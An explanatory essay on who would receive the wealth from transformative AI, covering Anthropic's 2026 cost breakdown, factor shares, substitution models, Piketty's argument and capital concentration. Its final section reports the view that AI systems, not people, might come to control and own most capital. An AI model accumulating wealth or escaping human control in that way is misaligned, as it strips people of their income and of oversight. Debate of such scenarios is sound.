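# Who should receive the wealth from transformative AI, how credit for it can be divided, and whether the work must be done now

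## What there is to divide, and who is paid now

Most adults live on their own pay, a relative's pay, or a pension or benefit funded partly by taxes on other people's pay. Wages are the main way people share in what an economy produces. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that arrangement, because a firm has little reason to keep paying a salary for a job that its software can do for less. If software replaced the worker, the job would still produce output, and that output would belong to someone.

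That raises a question of *distribution*, which is who receives income and wealth, and a question of *attribution*, which is how much of a jointly produced value to assign to each person or input behind it. Knowing what someone contributed does not settle what they should receive, though the two questions are easily confused because "I made it, so it is mine" is a very old argument for ownership. For example, a programmer spends fifteen years answering strangers' questions on a public forum, under terms that let others reuse her answers, and an AI company trains a coding model on them. Her answers may have improved the model a good deal, and the law may still give her no claim to the company's earnings from it. If her country's parliament votes every citizen a yearly payment from a tax on AI companies, she and a neighbour who has never posted anything online have equal claims to it, and parliament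 can set the payment without measuring her contribution.

### Transformative AI

Both questions become pressing if AI is *transformative*, meaning able to do nearly all economically valuable work, or to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a volume of papers from a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked economists to assume such AI exists and reason from there. They borrow the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It describes millions of AI systems that match or exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

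Software might be able to do most desk work for years before the economy looked very different. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Ben Jones argues in one of the conference papers that bottlenecks would remain even with unlimited machine intelligence, because new products would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to adopt them.

Transformative AI does not exist yet. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the average Anthropic employee costs the company about $107,000 a month, which it would probably not pay if its software could do all of their work. Anthropic does expect its models to matter more to its own research soon. In a filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it warned investors that it may "imminently" reach what its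 safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Even that would be a long way from machines doing nearly all the work in hospitals, on building sites and in offices.

### How economists divide a product

Economists sort what goes into production into *labour*, the work people do, and *capital*, the lasting things people own and produce with: machines, buildings, software and, for AI, the chips and data centres known as *compute*. (The same word also means the amount of calculation those chips perform.)

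Suppose a translation bureau has a fixed number of computers, and its ten translators produce 100 pages a day. An eleventh raises the total to only 106, because translators now have to wait for a free machine. Those six extra pages are a translator's *marginal product*, the output added by one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay fixed. If clients pay $20 a page, the eleventh translator is worth at most $120 a day to the bureau. Losing any one of the eleven would reduce output by the same six pages, so competition between employers tends to pull all their wages towards $120 a day.

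Wages then come to $1,320 of the day's $2,120 in takings. That 62% is the *labour share*, and the bureau owner's 38% is the *capital share*. Economists calculate both shares for whole countries and call them factor shares. AI could raise or lower the labour share, depending largely on whether it makes workers more useful or replaces them.

A translator's wage depends on what one more translator adds, which is different from what the translators made possible as a group. There would be no pages without any translators, and there might be none without the computers either. A market can therefore pay everyone involved without anyone working out how much each contributed.

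Now suppose the owner, who gets $800 a day, would keep the bureau open for as little as $270. The other $530 is *rent*, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep an input in use. It might come from a monopoly, such as the only licence to translate court documents, or from something nobody can make more of, such as land in a good location. Rent is attractive to tax because the owner would, in principle, keep the bureau open without it. Workers can also earn rent if their skills are scarce enough.

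The clients gain too. A client who would have paid $50 for a page but pays $20 is $30 better off. Economists call this difference *consumer surplus*, and it isn't anyone's income. If AI cut the price of a page to a few cents, the clients' surplus would grow while the bureau's revenue collapsed, and official statistics would reflect the lost revenue more readily than the clients' gain. Agrawal and colleagues describe a chapter in which Coyle and Poquiz argue that gross domestic product similarly misses much of the value of free digital goods and of improvements in personalised services.

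The last distinction is between *income*, which people receive over a period such as a year, and *wealth*, which is what they own at a given moment, less their debts. A pensioner in a valuable house may have plenty of wealth but little income. The money now being made in AI also comes more as wealth than as income.

### One dollar spent on Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The rest came from subscriptions. Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper models, costs $10 per million tokens written, so a dollar buys 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

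The table shows how that dollar was divided in the accounts for July to September 2026. The revenue and compute figures come from *Anthropic, Amended* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a financial newsletter. The staff bill figure comes from Kabir. The donation charge and the total come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* by Nolan (2026). "Everything else" is what remains after subtraction.

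| Where the money went | $ million | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 9,863 | 58 |
| Staff | about 1,700 | 10 |
| Matching employees' gifts to charity (no cash paid) | about 2,000 | 12 |
| Everything else | about 3,960 | 23 |
| **Total operating expenses** | **17,523** | **103** |
| **Revenue** | **16,956** | **100** |

More than half of the dollar goes on compute. Some of this pays for answering customers and some for developing the next model. In the previous quarter, the figure was 48 cents. It rose because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. Some or all of that capacity may have come from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX earned $5.0 billion in the same quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg has reported to be Anthropic. Part of the premium looks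 like economic rent, because chips are scarce and their owners would probably have kept them running at the lower contract prices.

Data-centre owners pass much of the money on to their suppliers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts processors and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If the rent divided in the same way, some 46 of the 58 cents would go to equipment makers. That is probably too high, since the rent also has to cover electricity, interest and the landlord's profit. Energy suppliers are also paid out of the 58 cents. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* by Global Data Center Hub (2026) describes Anthropic as renting its power along with its chips and buildings, in some cases for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. The power companies' share can't be calculated from the accounts, because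 they combine compute and infrastructure into one expense.

Dividing the quarterly staff bill by the average cost of an employee suggests that the staff's ten cents go to roughly 5,300 people. Part of their pay is in shares. Anthropic publishes an "adjusted" result that excludes pay in shares and the charity charge, and by that measure it kept 15 cents of each dollar as profit. The gap between the adjusted and unadjusted results implies about $1.1 billion of pay in shares for the quarter. If the $1.7 billion staff bill includes that amount, well over half of what these workers earned took the form of capital.

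"Everything else" includes the cut that cloud companies take when customers buy Claude through them. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* by Axios (2026), Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI, its main rival, counts only its own share of certain sales. Comparing cents per dollar between the two companies therefore requires care.

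Epoch AI, a research group, has used 2025 figures to break down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It divides spending into compute for research, other compute, staff and "other", with no separate category for data suppliers. MiniMax spent 57% on compute and 15% on staff, while Z.ai spent 62% and 23%. Any payments the two firms made for data are presumably in "other", along with marketing and office costs. The programmer from the forum gets nothing at any point in this chain, but these figures don't measure what her answers would sell for if a company had to buy them.

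These figures don't give the AI industry's factor shares, because cloud companies pay engineers and electricians out of their 58 cents, and chip makers have payrolls too. Finding labour's share would require tracing every payment until it became someone's wage, profit or rent. The table also leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That money stayed with the people and firms who use Claude.

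Investors are paid last, and until recently they were putting money in. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, so more than half of what its staff and suppliers received came from investors. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue from customers covered nearly all of the company's spending. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion of its future revenue to the owners of compute, according to Rijo, and Sacra estimates that roughly half of that falls before 2031.

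Investors have gained wealth but hardly any income. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, according to Amazon's quarterly report as cited in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's entire revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. The rise in Anthropic's value also produced most of its $104 billion net loss over those months, because accounting rules made it book a charge as the notes it had issued to investors became more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He expects no dividends.

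Some companies appear at several points along the chain, so payments spread across more suppliers in the table would not necessarily reach more owners. Sacra notes that Google sells Claude through its cloud service, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Google also competes with Claude. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, finds that close to half of the $34 billion in costs in one set of OpenAI's accounts went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder.

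Members of the public who bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026 acquired a claim on its future profits but very little say in what it does. Under the structure described in the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board.

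### Four views of who should get the gains

Views on what should happen to this money, and to the much larger sums that transformative AI might bring, fall roughly into four camps. The first would rely on markets, expecting competition to push prices down until most of the gain reaches people as customers and workers. The second would leave alone who earns the income, then tax it and pay money out to everyone, for instance as a *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment without conditions. The third wants people to own a stake in the companies and machines, in their own names or through a public fund, and to live partly on the returns. The fourth would pay the people whose writing, pictures and work trained the models, and it is the only one that requires deciding how much credit each contributor deserves.

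## The case that markets will spread the gains

Those who would leave distribution to markets expect competition among AI companies to force prices down. They also expect the work that still needs people to pay better as everything around it gets cheaper. Some add that customers will still want to be served by people. Income would then spread without legislation or generosity from AI companies.

### Competition and the price of AI

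The best-known evidence on prices comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared profits above the normal return on capital with the gains from better technology, across American business outside farming. Innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first. Their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up, so roughly half had gone within three years. Buyers got nearly all the rest of the gain through lower prices.

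If AI were worth $100 trillion to society over its lifetime, 2.2% would still be $2.2 trillion, which might go to the shareholders of just three or four companies. Everyone else would get the other $97.8 trillion, though not necessarily in equal parts.

Whether AI labs resemble the firms in Nordhaus's data depends largely on how quickly others can copy them. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, compared electricity with social media in a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Everybody uses both, but most of the benefit of electricity went to its users, while the social media platforms kept the rents. Imas thinks much will depend on open models, which anyone can download and run. If they stay six to nine months behind the best private models, a lab's lead will wear off much faster than the profits Nordhaus measured. Anthropic's price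 cuts and discounts in 2026 look more like the electricity case. But a lab might pull away from its rivals if its models learned from every job they did or designed better successors, and the postwar record is a poor guide to that possibility.

Even if AI labs keep very little of the gains, the public could still miss out. Suppliers could take a large share, because nobody can copy a chip factory or a power station in six months, and more than half of Anthropic's revenue already goes on compute. Many of the labs' customers are also firms, so a price cut reaches the public only if those firms face competition. An insurer without rivals could use cheap AI to handle claims and still charge the same premiums.

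### Low prices by choice

A lab with few rivals could still decide to charge little. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Schnidman and Korinek find that a developer that wants to benefit humanity can raise social welfare more by lowering prices than by extracting large profits. They also find that it can charge less to customers in poor countries or others in particular need. An older proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020) from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would instead have AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits.

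Suppose an AI tutor costs $1 a month to run. A hundred families would pay up to $20 for it, and a hundred poorer families would pay up to $5. A lab that must charge everyone the same price makes the most money at $20, when it sells only to the richer families and earns $1,900 it could give away. At a price of $1, all 200 families buy, and together they are $2,300 better off. The extra $400 is the gain to the poorer families, who wouldn't have bought the tutor at $20. Donating the lab's profits can't recover that gain, because the lab never earned it.

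But $1,900 of the $2,300 goes to the richer families. If the lab could deliver its whole donation to the poorer ones, they would gain much more from it than from the low price. Charging richer families $20 and poorer ones $1 avoids the conflict, since everyone gets a tutor and the lab still has $1,900 to donate. The case for low prices is therefore strongest where a lab can tell rich customers from poor ones and stop resale between them, or where nobody trusts it to make the donation. It also assumes that the lab has enough market power to choose its prices and is willing to use that power to benefit others.

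Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work through a related problem with a single firm that controls an AI able to copy human skills. A monopolist interested only in profit sets its price so that

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

where P is the price, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. If ε is 2, the price is double the cost. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M, which falls towards 0 as the firm cares more about society's total gain. With M at 0.5, the price would be only a third above cost. M can rise above 1 if the firm mainly wants to protect workers from sudden losses of pay.

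They then imagine, for each of 525 American occupations, an AI that does the job at half the cost of a person. In every case the gain in efficiency outweighs the harm to distribution, because the losses don't fall mainly on low-paid workers. They conclude that a socially minded firm should price close to cost, except perhaps in the very short run, while workers are still adjusting. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The calculation leaves out catastrophic risks from AI. That omission matters because Schnidman and Korinek also find that competitive markets would provide too little safety. Competition that lowers prices could also leave less time for testing.

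### Work that machines leave scarce

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians still earn far more than they did then, because orchestras have to compete for people who could work in industries where productivity has risen. Through this *Baumol effect*, progress in one part of the economy raises pay in parts where productivity has hardly changed.

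Jones (2026) uses a similar idea, *weak links*, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. The tasks that remain slow limit overall productivity, and people who can do them have a scarce skill to sell.

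Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a formula. For a product that takes two tasks, A and B, it reads

Output = (A^((σ−1)/σ) + B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes the tasks *gross complements*, so if one becomes abundant, its share of income falls. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1 / (1/A + 1/B).

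Suppose 100 people do task A and another 100 do task B, each completing one unit of their task a day, and together they produce 50 units of output, or a quarter of a unit per worker. Machines then begin doing unlimited amounts of task A at no cost, so output equals the amount of task B completed. If everyone who did A can switch to B, output rises to 200 and each worker earns a whole unit, four times the old wage. The machines' owners earn nothing, since one more unit of A has no value. If nobody can switch, output is 100 and the people doing B get all of it. Labour's total income still doubles, but the half of the workers who did A earn nothing.

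The gain depends heavily on σ. With no switching, output doubles at σ = 0.5 but rises by only 19% at σ = 0.2. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones that also gives 19%, for AI replacing all cognitive labour, or about half of the economy's inputs. So the bottlenecks that protect workers' share of income also limit the growth of total income.

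How long they will last is in dispute. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation and the discovery of new ideas speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They built their history of which tasks machines took over, and when, by questioning ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

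Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this belief in bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts annual growth of at least 30%, compared with the 13% that Jones's fastest scenario reaches by 2040. The higher forecast assumes that automation arrives sooner.

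Fast growth could help workers even if their share of income fell. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares an economy that grows 2% a year without AI, with labour getting 60% of income, to one that grows faster with AI. After ten years of 10% growth, labour's share could fall to 28% and workers as a group would still earn as much as they would have without AI. After ten years of 5% growth, it could fall only to about 45%.

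This argument and the one about weak links are stronger together. Slow growth would suggest that bottlenecks remain and that people who can clear them are still paid to do so, while fast growth would allow labour's share to fall without making workers as a group poorer. They would lose if their share fell sharply while growth stayed ordinary. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, told Patel that this could happen but that the range of conditions for it looks narrow. AI would have to be cheap enough to replace people in many jobs but not cheap enough to make the economy much richer.

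### Paying for a person

Imas's own argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. He expects people to pay for some services partly because a human provides them, and calls this part of the economy the *relational sector*. *What will be scarce?* (2026), his essay carried by MIT FutureTech, starts with Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this had been a mistake. The company is now hiring more baristas per shop, and its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats with getting customers to stay.

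One company's change of strategy is weak evidence, and Starbucks's customers mostly have wages to spend. Imas described a more direct test to Patel. He and his colleagues had people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people bid much more for a print by a person than for one by an AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value while the AI print lost none. Imas thinks the bidders wanted a connection with the artist. If he is right, people should pay a larger premium for human work done for one customer at a time, such as nursing, teaching or serving coffee, than for anything that one person can make for millions.

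He also thinks ballerinas are the wrong example. A doctor's job includes filling out insurance forms, calling drug companies and talking with patients. Software could take over everything except talking with patients, and the job would still be relational if patients paid more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

Patel objects that this human economy is "not a closed loop". The barista spends some of her pay on other people's services and some on things that machines make. The money she spends on machine-made things leaves the human economy, and the machines don't return it by buying services from people.

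Money that workers spend on machin­e-made goods can return to them, though, if the machines' owners spend it on services from people. Suppose workers spend half their pay on one another's services, and owners spend a tenth of their income on such services and the rest on machines and their output. Workers' total income then settles at a fifth of the owners', so labour's share is about 17%. If owners spend only 1% on people's services, labour's share is about 2%. Most of the argument is therefore about how much rich people will want services from other people.

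Trammell expects people to want new things. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who foresees automation and assumes that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use, and so will spend everything on singers. Instead, machines brought thousands of new goods, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell's central prediction is that this will happen again, "though it could go either way". He adds that some rich people never seem to have enough capital. Because they save more than others, they could come to own most of the wealth over time, and their spending would go almost entirely to machines.

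Imas replies that past tycoons gave their money away or died, and that people usually want wealth partly for the admiration it brings. He doesn't claim to know how large the relational sector will be. Economists would first have to measure, job by job, the extra amount customers will pay to keep a person involved, and hardly anyone has done so.

### How the mechanisms could fail

Market power is the obvious reason prices might not fall. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports AI from a supplier with market power. The supplier charges a fee for each use, which raises local firms' costs, and a fee for access, which keeps some firms out. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier recovers the money through the other. Displaced workers may suffer what the paper calls a "double harm", in which cheap AI lowers their real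 wages and a later rise in its price hurts them again.

Bottlenecks protect only the people who can do the remaining work. Imas notes that telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940, mostly found other work at lower pay. The protection also ends when machines can do every task, which is when growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. It might end even earlier. Patel and Trammell point out that once AI systems do most of a job very quickly and reliably, a human at one step could slow the whole job or lower its quality. A firm might then automate that step even if a person could do it more cheaply.

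Demand for human service could fade as people get used to the alternatives. Some patients may come to prefer an AI therapist, and licensing rules that now require a person could change. Imas says his argument works only if people are unlike horses, which machines could replace because nobody cared what pulled the cart. Customers would have to value the human being as part of what they are buying, in enough jobs to employ most people who want work.

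Cheap goods don't help people who have no money, even if prices fall by 99%, and AI won't make more land to live on. Trammell notes that even small savings could buy a great deal if returns were high and prices were falling fast, but many people have no savings. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that if machines made human expertise economically worthless, the main problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that gives most adults the means to earn. Korinek (2022) concludes in a Brookings working paper that if wages fall a long way, avoiding mass misery will require either widely spread ownership of capital or public benefits.

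## The case that owners of capital will receive nearly everything

AI adds chips, robots and software to the economy, all of which are capital. If this capital is useful only with human workers, then as it accumulates, workers become scarcer relative to it and their wages rise. If it can produce goods and services without them, its owners could end up with almost all income.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that machines will eventually need no workers, and that wealth will then concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive. Some economists replied that their assumptions were too extreme, while other critics thought they weren't extreme enough, because people might not own the capital at all.

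### Why substitution decides the split

Economists often write an economy's output as

Y = (aK^t + (1−a)L^t)^(1/t)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. The number t measures how easily capital replaces labour. It equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution from Jones and Tonetti's formula. So t is negative when capital and labour are gross complements. It is positive when they are *gross substitutes*, which means that whichever becomes abundant takes a larger share of income.

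If each unit of capital earns its marginal product, capital's share of income is

aK^t / (aK^t + (1−a)L^t)

Adding capital changes only K^t. When t is negative, K^t shrinks as K grows, so capital's share falls; when t is positive, both rise. In the table, a = 1/3, labour is one unit, and capital is multiplied by ten and by a hundred.

| Capital | Capital share if t = −1 | Wage if t = −1 | Capital share if t = 0.5 | Wage if t = 0.5 |
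|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.36 | 61% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.49 | 83% | 2.67 |

With t at −1, if owners come to have 100 times as much capital, their total earnings fall to about 2% of what they were before. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner who digs another oasis earns more, but if they all dig, the price of water falls so far that they earn less in total, and everyone who drinks the water gains.

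With t at 0.5, labour's share drops from 67% to 17%, yet the wage quadruples. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI that substitutes for workers, with both using other equipment. In that model, more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers passes 1, but it lowers the wage only once the elasticity passes about 3. Between those values, workers get richer, though more slowly than the owners of AI.

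### Piketty and the past

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so their fortunes grow faster until a war or an heir's overspending reduces them. But this widens the gap in incomes only if capital's share of income doesn't fall as capital accumulates, which requires that t not be negative.

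Trammell and Patel think it has been negative all along. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already produce goods without workers, investment alone could have kept economies growing, and each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries.

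Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. Capital's share of income dipped in those years, but it would have risen if capital and labor were gross complements. Trammell and Patel answer that governments were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern when he left out housing and accounted for depreciation and price changes.

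Some economists side with Piketty. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes work by Karabarbounis and Neiman that puts the elasticity above 1. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the question as contested and warns that the elasticity may not be stable. Most estimates still support Trammell and Patel, but they all come from economies whose machines needed people, so they can't show what the elasticity would be for machines that don't.

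Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every product, or a close enough substitute for it, and that there is plenty of capital. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages. Trammell told Patel that no product has been fully automated yet. Capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics when labor along the whole supply chain is counted, and that share has been very stable.

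### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would therefore rise to around 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

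In practice, rich and poor hold different assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house can't be used to make chips or robots. Company shares are likely to gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%, which puts the Gini coefficient for shares above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

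They expect it to go on rising, because some people will save more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests its whole return and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family owns about 99% of their combined wealth, although the second is 117 times as rich as when it started.

In the past, some heirs squandered their fortunes and company founders overtook rich families. Trammell and Patel think both would happen less. Trusts could keep heirs from spending what they inherit, and the owners themselves might live much longer. An AI able to start a company would belong to somebody who already had capital. In the long run, the richest investors would also be those who took the right amount of risk, since cautious investors would fall behind and reckless ones would go bust.

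The rich may also earn higher returns. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Usually only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in them while they grow fastest. Trammell sounded less worried by June 2026. He told Patel that private firms still made up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that buying a slice of the whole market would probably get easier. He also expected Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public before long. Anthropic did so that November, though by then earlier investors such as Amazon had made large gains.

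### Whether labour's share could reach zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income to perhaps 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless workers became worthless, capital would have to grow for ever to reach that point. But investors add capital only while the return covers what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete, plus perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting.

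With t again at 0.5 and the formula's numbers read as yearly returns, the return on one more unit of capital starts at 33%, falls to 13% once there is 100 times as much capital, and never drops below 11%. If investors need only 8%, they never stop adding capital, and its share rises toward 100%. If they need 15%, they stop at about 33 times the starting amount, and capital's share settles at 74%.

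Albrecht thinks AI will raise the required return, because the progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% indefinitely. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. But progress also makes new machines cheaper or more productive, which raises the return on buying them, so fast depreciation doesn't settle the question.

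Capital's share can also approach 100% while t stays negative. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this happens even though the tasks in the economy are gross complements, because machines keep taking over more of them. The bottlenecks that protect workers' pay in Jones's argument still exist, but machines clear them one after another. How far this goes depends on whether some tasks stay human permanently, as Imas expects of the relational sector.

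Trammell has become less certain of the essay's claim that the robot owners' share "will rise to 1". He told Patel that people might tire of machine-made goods faster than machines could produce more of them, which would lower capital's share.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht misses the point, since it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has replaced all of it. Albrecht is more interested in the decades before that. Even in those decades, a capital share of 80% would leave workers with 20% of income, a third of their current share.

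### Chips and robots, or software

"Capital" covers both an AI model and the chips it runs on, which often belong to different companies. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the two. In their model, physical capital K, which includes compute and robots as well as buildings and older machines, carries out instructions S. The instructions come from human thinking, H, or from AI software:

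Y = (αK^θ + (1−α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The numbers θ and ω work as t did above. Growiec and colleagues keep θ negative, so production always requires both hardware and instructions, and they change ω as AI improves.

As long as AI is only a tool, ω is negative. AI software takes a growing share of income at first, then loses nearly all of that share as human thinking becomes the bottleneck. If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, software's high earnings may last longer, but they fade in the same way. Once AI can replace people in every essential task, ω is positive. The share of income paid for human thinking then falls towards zero, AI software's share eventually does too, and the owners of compute, robots and other physical capital receive nearly everything.

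That outcome depends on θ staying below zero. Suppose hardware has a weight of one third and instructions two thirds, and instructions become 100 times as plentiful while the hardware stays the same. Hardware's share would rise from 33% to 98% if θ were −1, but fall to 5% if θ were 0.5, with most of the rest going to the software's owners.

A negative θ is plausible, because software can't run without a chip, and programs are far easier to copy than chip factories. Patel notes that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips now exist.

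The result also requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. Growiec and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that hardware and instructions grow at the same rate in the long run. Under that assumption, the formula implies that both shares stay constant instead of one falling towards zero. The model also does not specify monopoly power, and a lab without close rivals might keep charging high prices for software that costs almost nothing to copy.

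Even in this model, AI companies could do very well for a while, because software's share may rise sharply before hardware becomes the bottleneck. Fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general, so inequality could temporarily exceed its long-run level. Growiec and colleagues would rather tax or share out hardware than tax the use of AI models, because software's share later declines.

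Robots might also build chips and more robots, in which case something else would become scarce. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in an interview on the podcast *Justified Posteriors* that it would be natural resources. If so, the owners of machines would eventually lose income to the owners of land and minerals, much as workers had lost it to them. Trammell and Patel agree about the very long run but point out that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, and that this share may stay low for a long time. Halperin concedes that nobody knows how fast it would rise, and the Growiec model can't be used to estimate this because it includes neither land nor energy.

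### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers, and imported machines and methods made those workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think full automation would end this catch-up, because a factory without workers gains nothing from moving to a country with low wages. Income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person each country started with. A country that started with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would continue to have about a tenth of the US income per person.

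Oil and minerals would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states for the energy, not the local workforce. But natural resources account for a small part of world income, and much of that doesn't reach people in poor countries. For instance, foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

A country could also lose ownership of its capital. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a foreign owner of AI uses the profits to buy a country's entire capital stock. This result depends heavily on assuming a closed economy, where the foreigner can spend those profits only on local assets. With trade, the model gives a range of outcomes. Growiec and colleagues add that when profits leave the country, incomes at home can become more equal even as the country gets poorer, so a low Gini coefficient could be a bad sign.

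Trammell advises developing countries to start investing in the AI supply chain now, through a public fund or by helping citizens buy shares. He told Patel that they should also train people, in case AI develops slowly. Imas was somewhat more hopeful. He thinks poor countries could skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, if open models stay nearly as good as the best private ones. Buying shares protects more directly against full automation, but the countries that most need that protection have the least money to invest.

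### Whether people would keep the capital

Mowshowitz grants that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises and calls this "basic math". But he objects to their unstated premises that people will remain the main owners of capital and keep control of machines that think better than they do, and that today's property rights will survive however large the fortunes become. He thinks AI systems would be much more likely to end up with the wealth.

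AI systems could accumulate capital without stealing anything if the law allowed them to own property. Those that invested best and spent least would accumulate the most, like the family that reinvested its whole return. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. He argues that new kinds of capital would appear quickly and that AI systems would know much more than people about which were worth owning.

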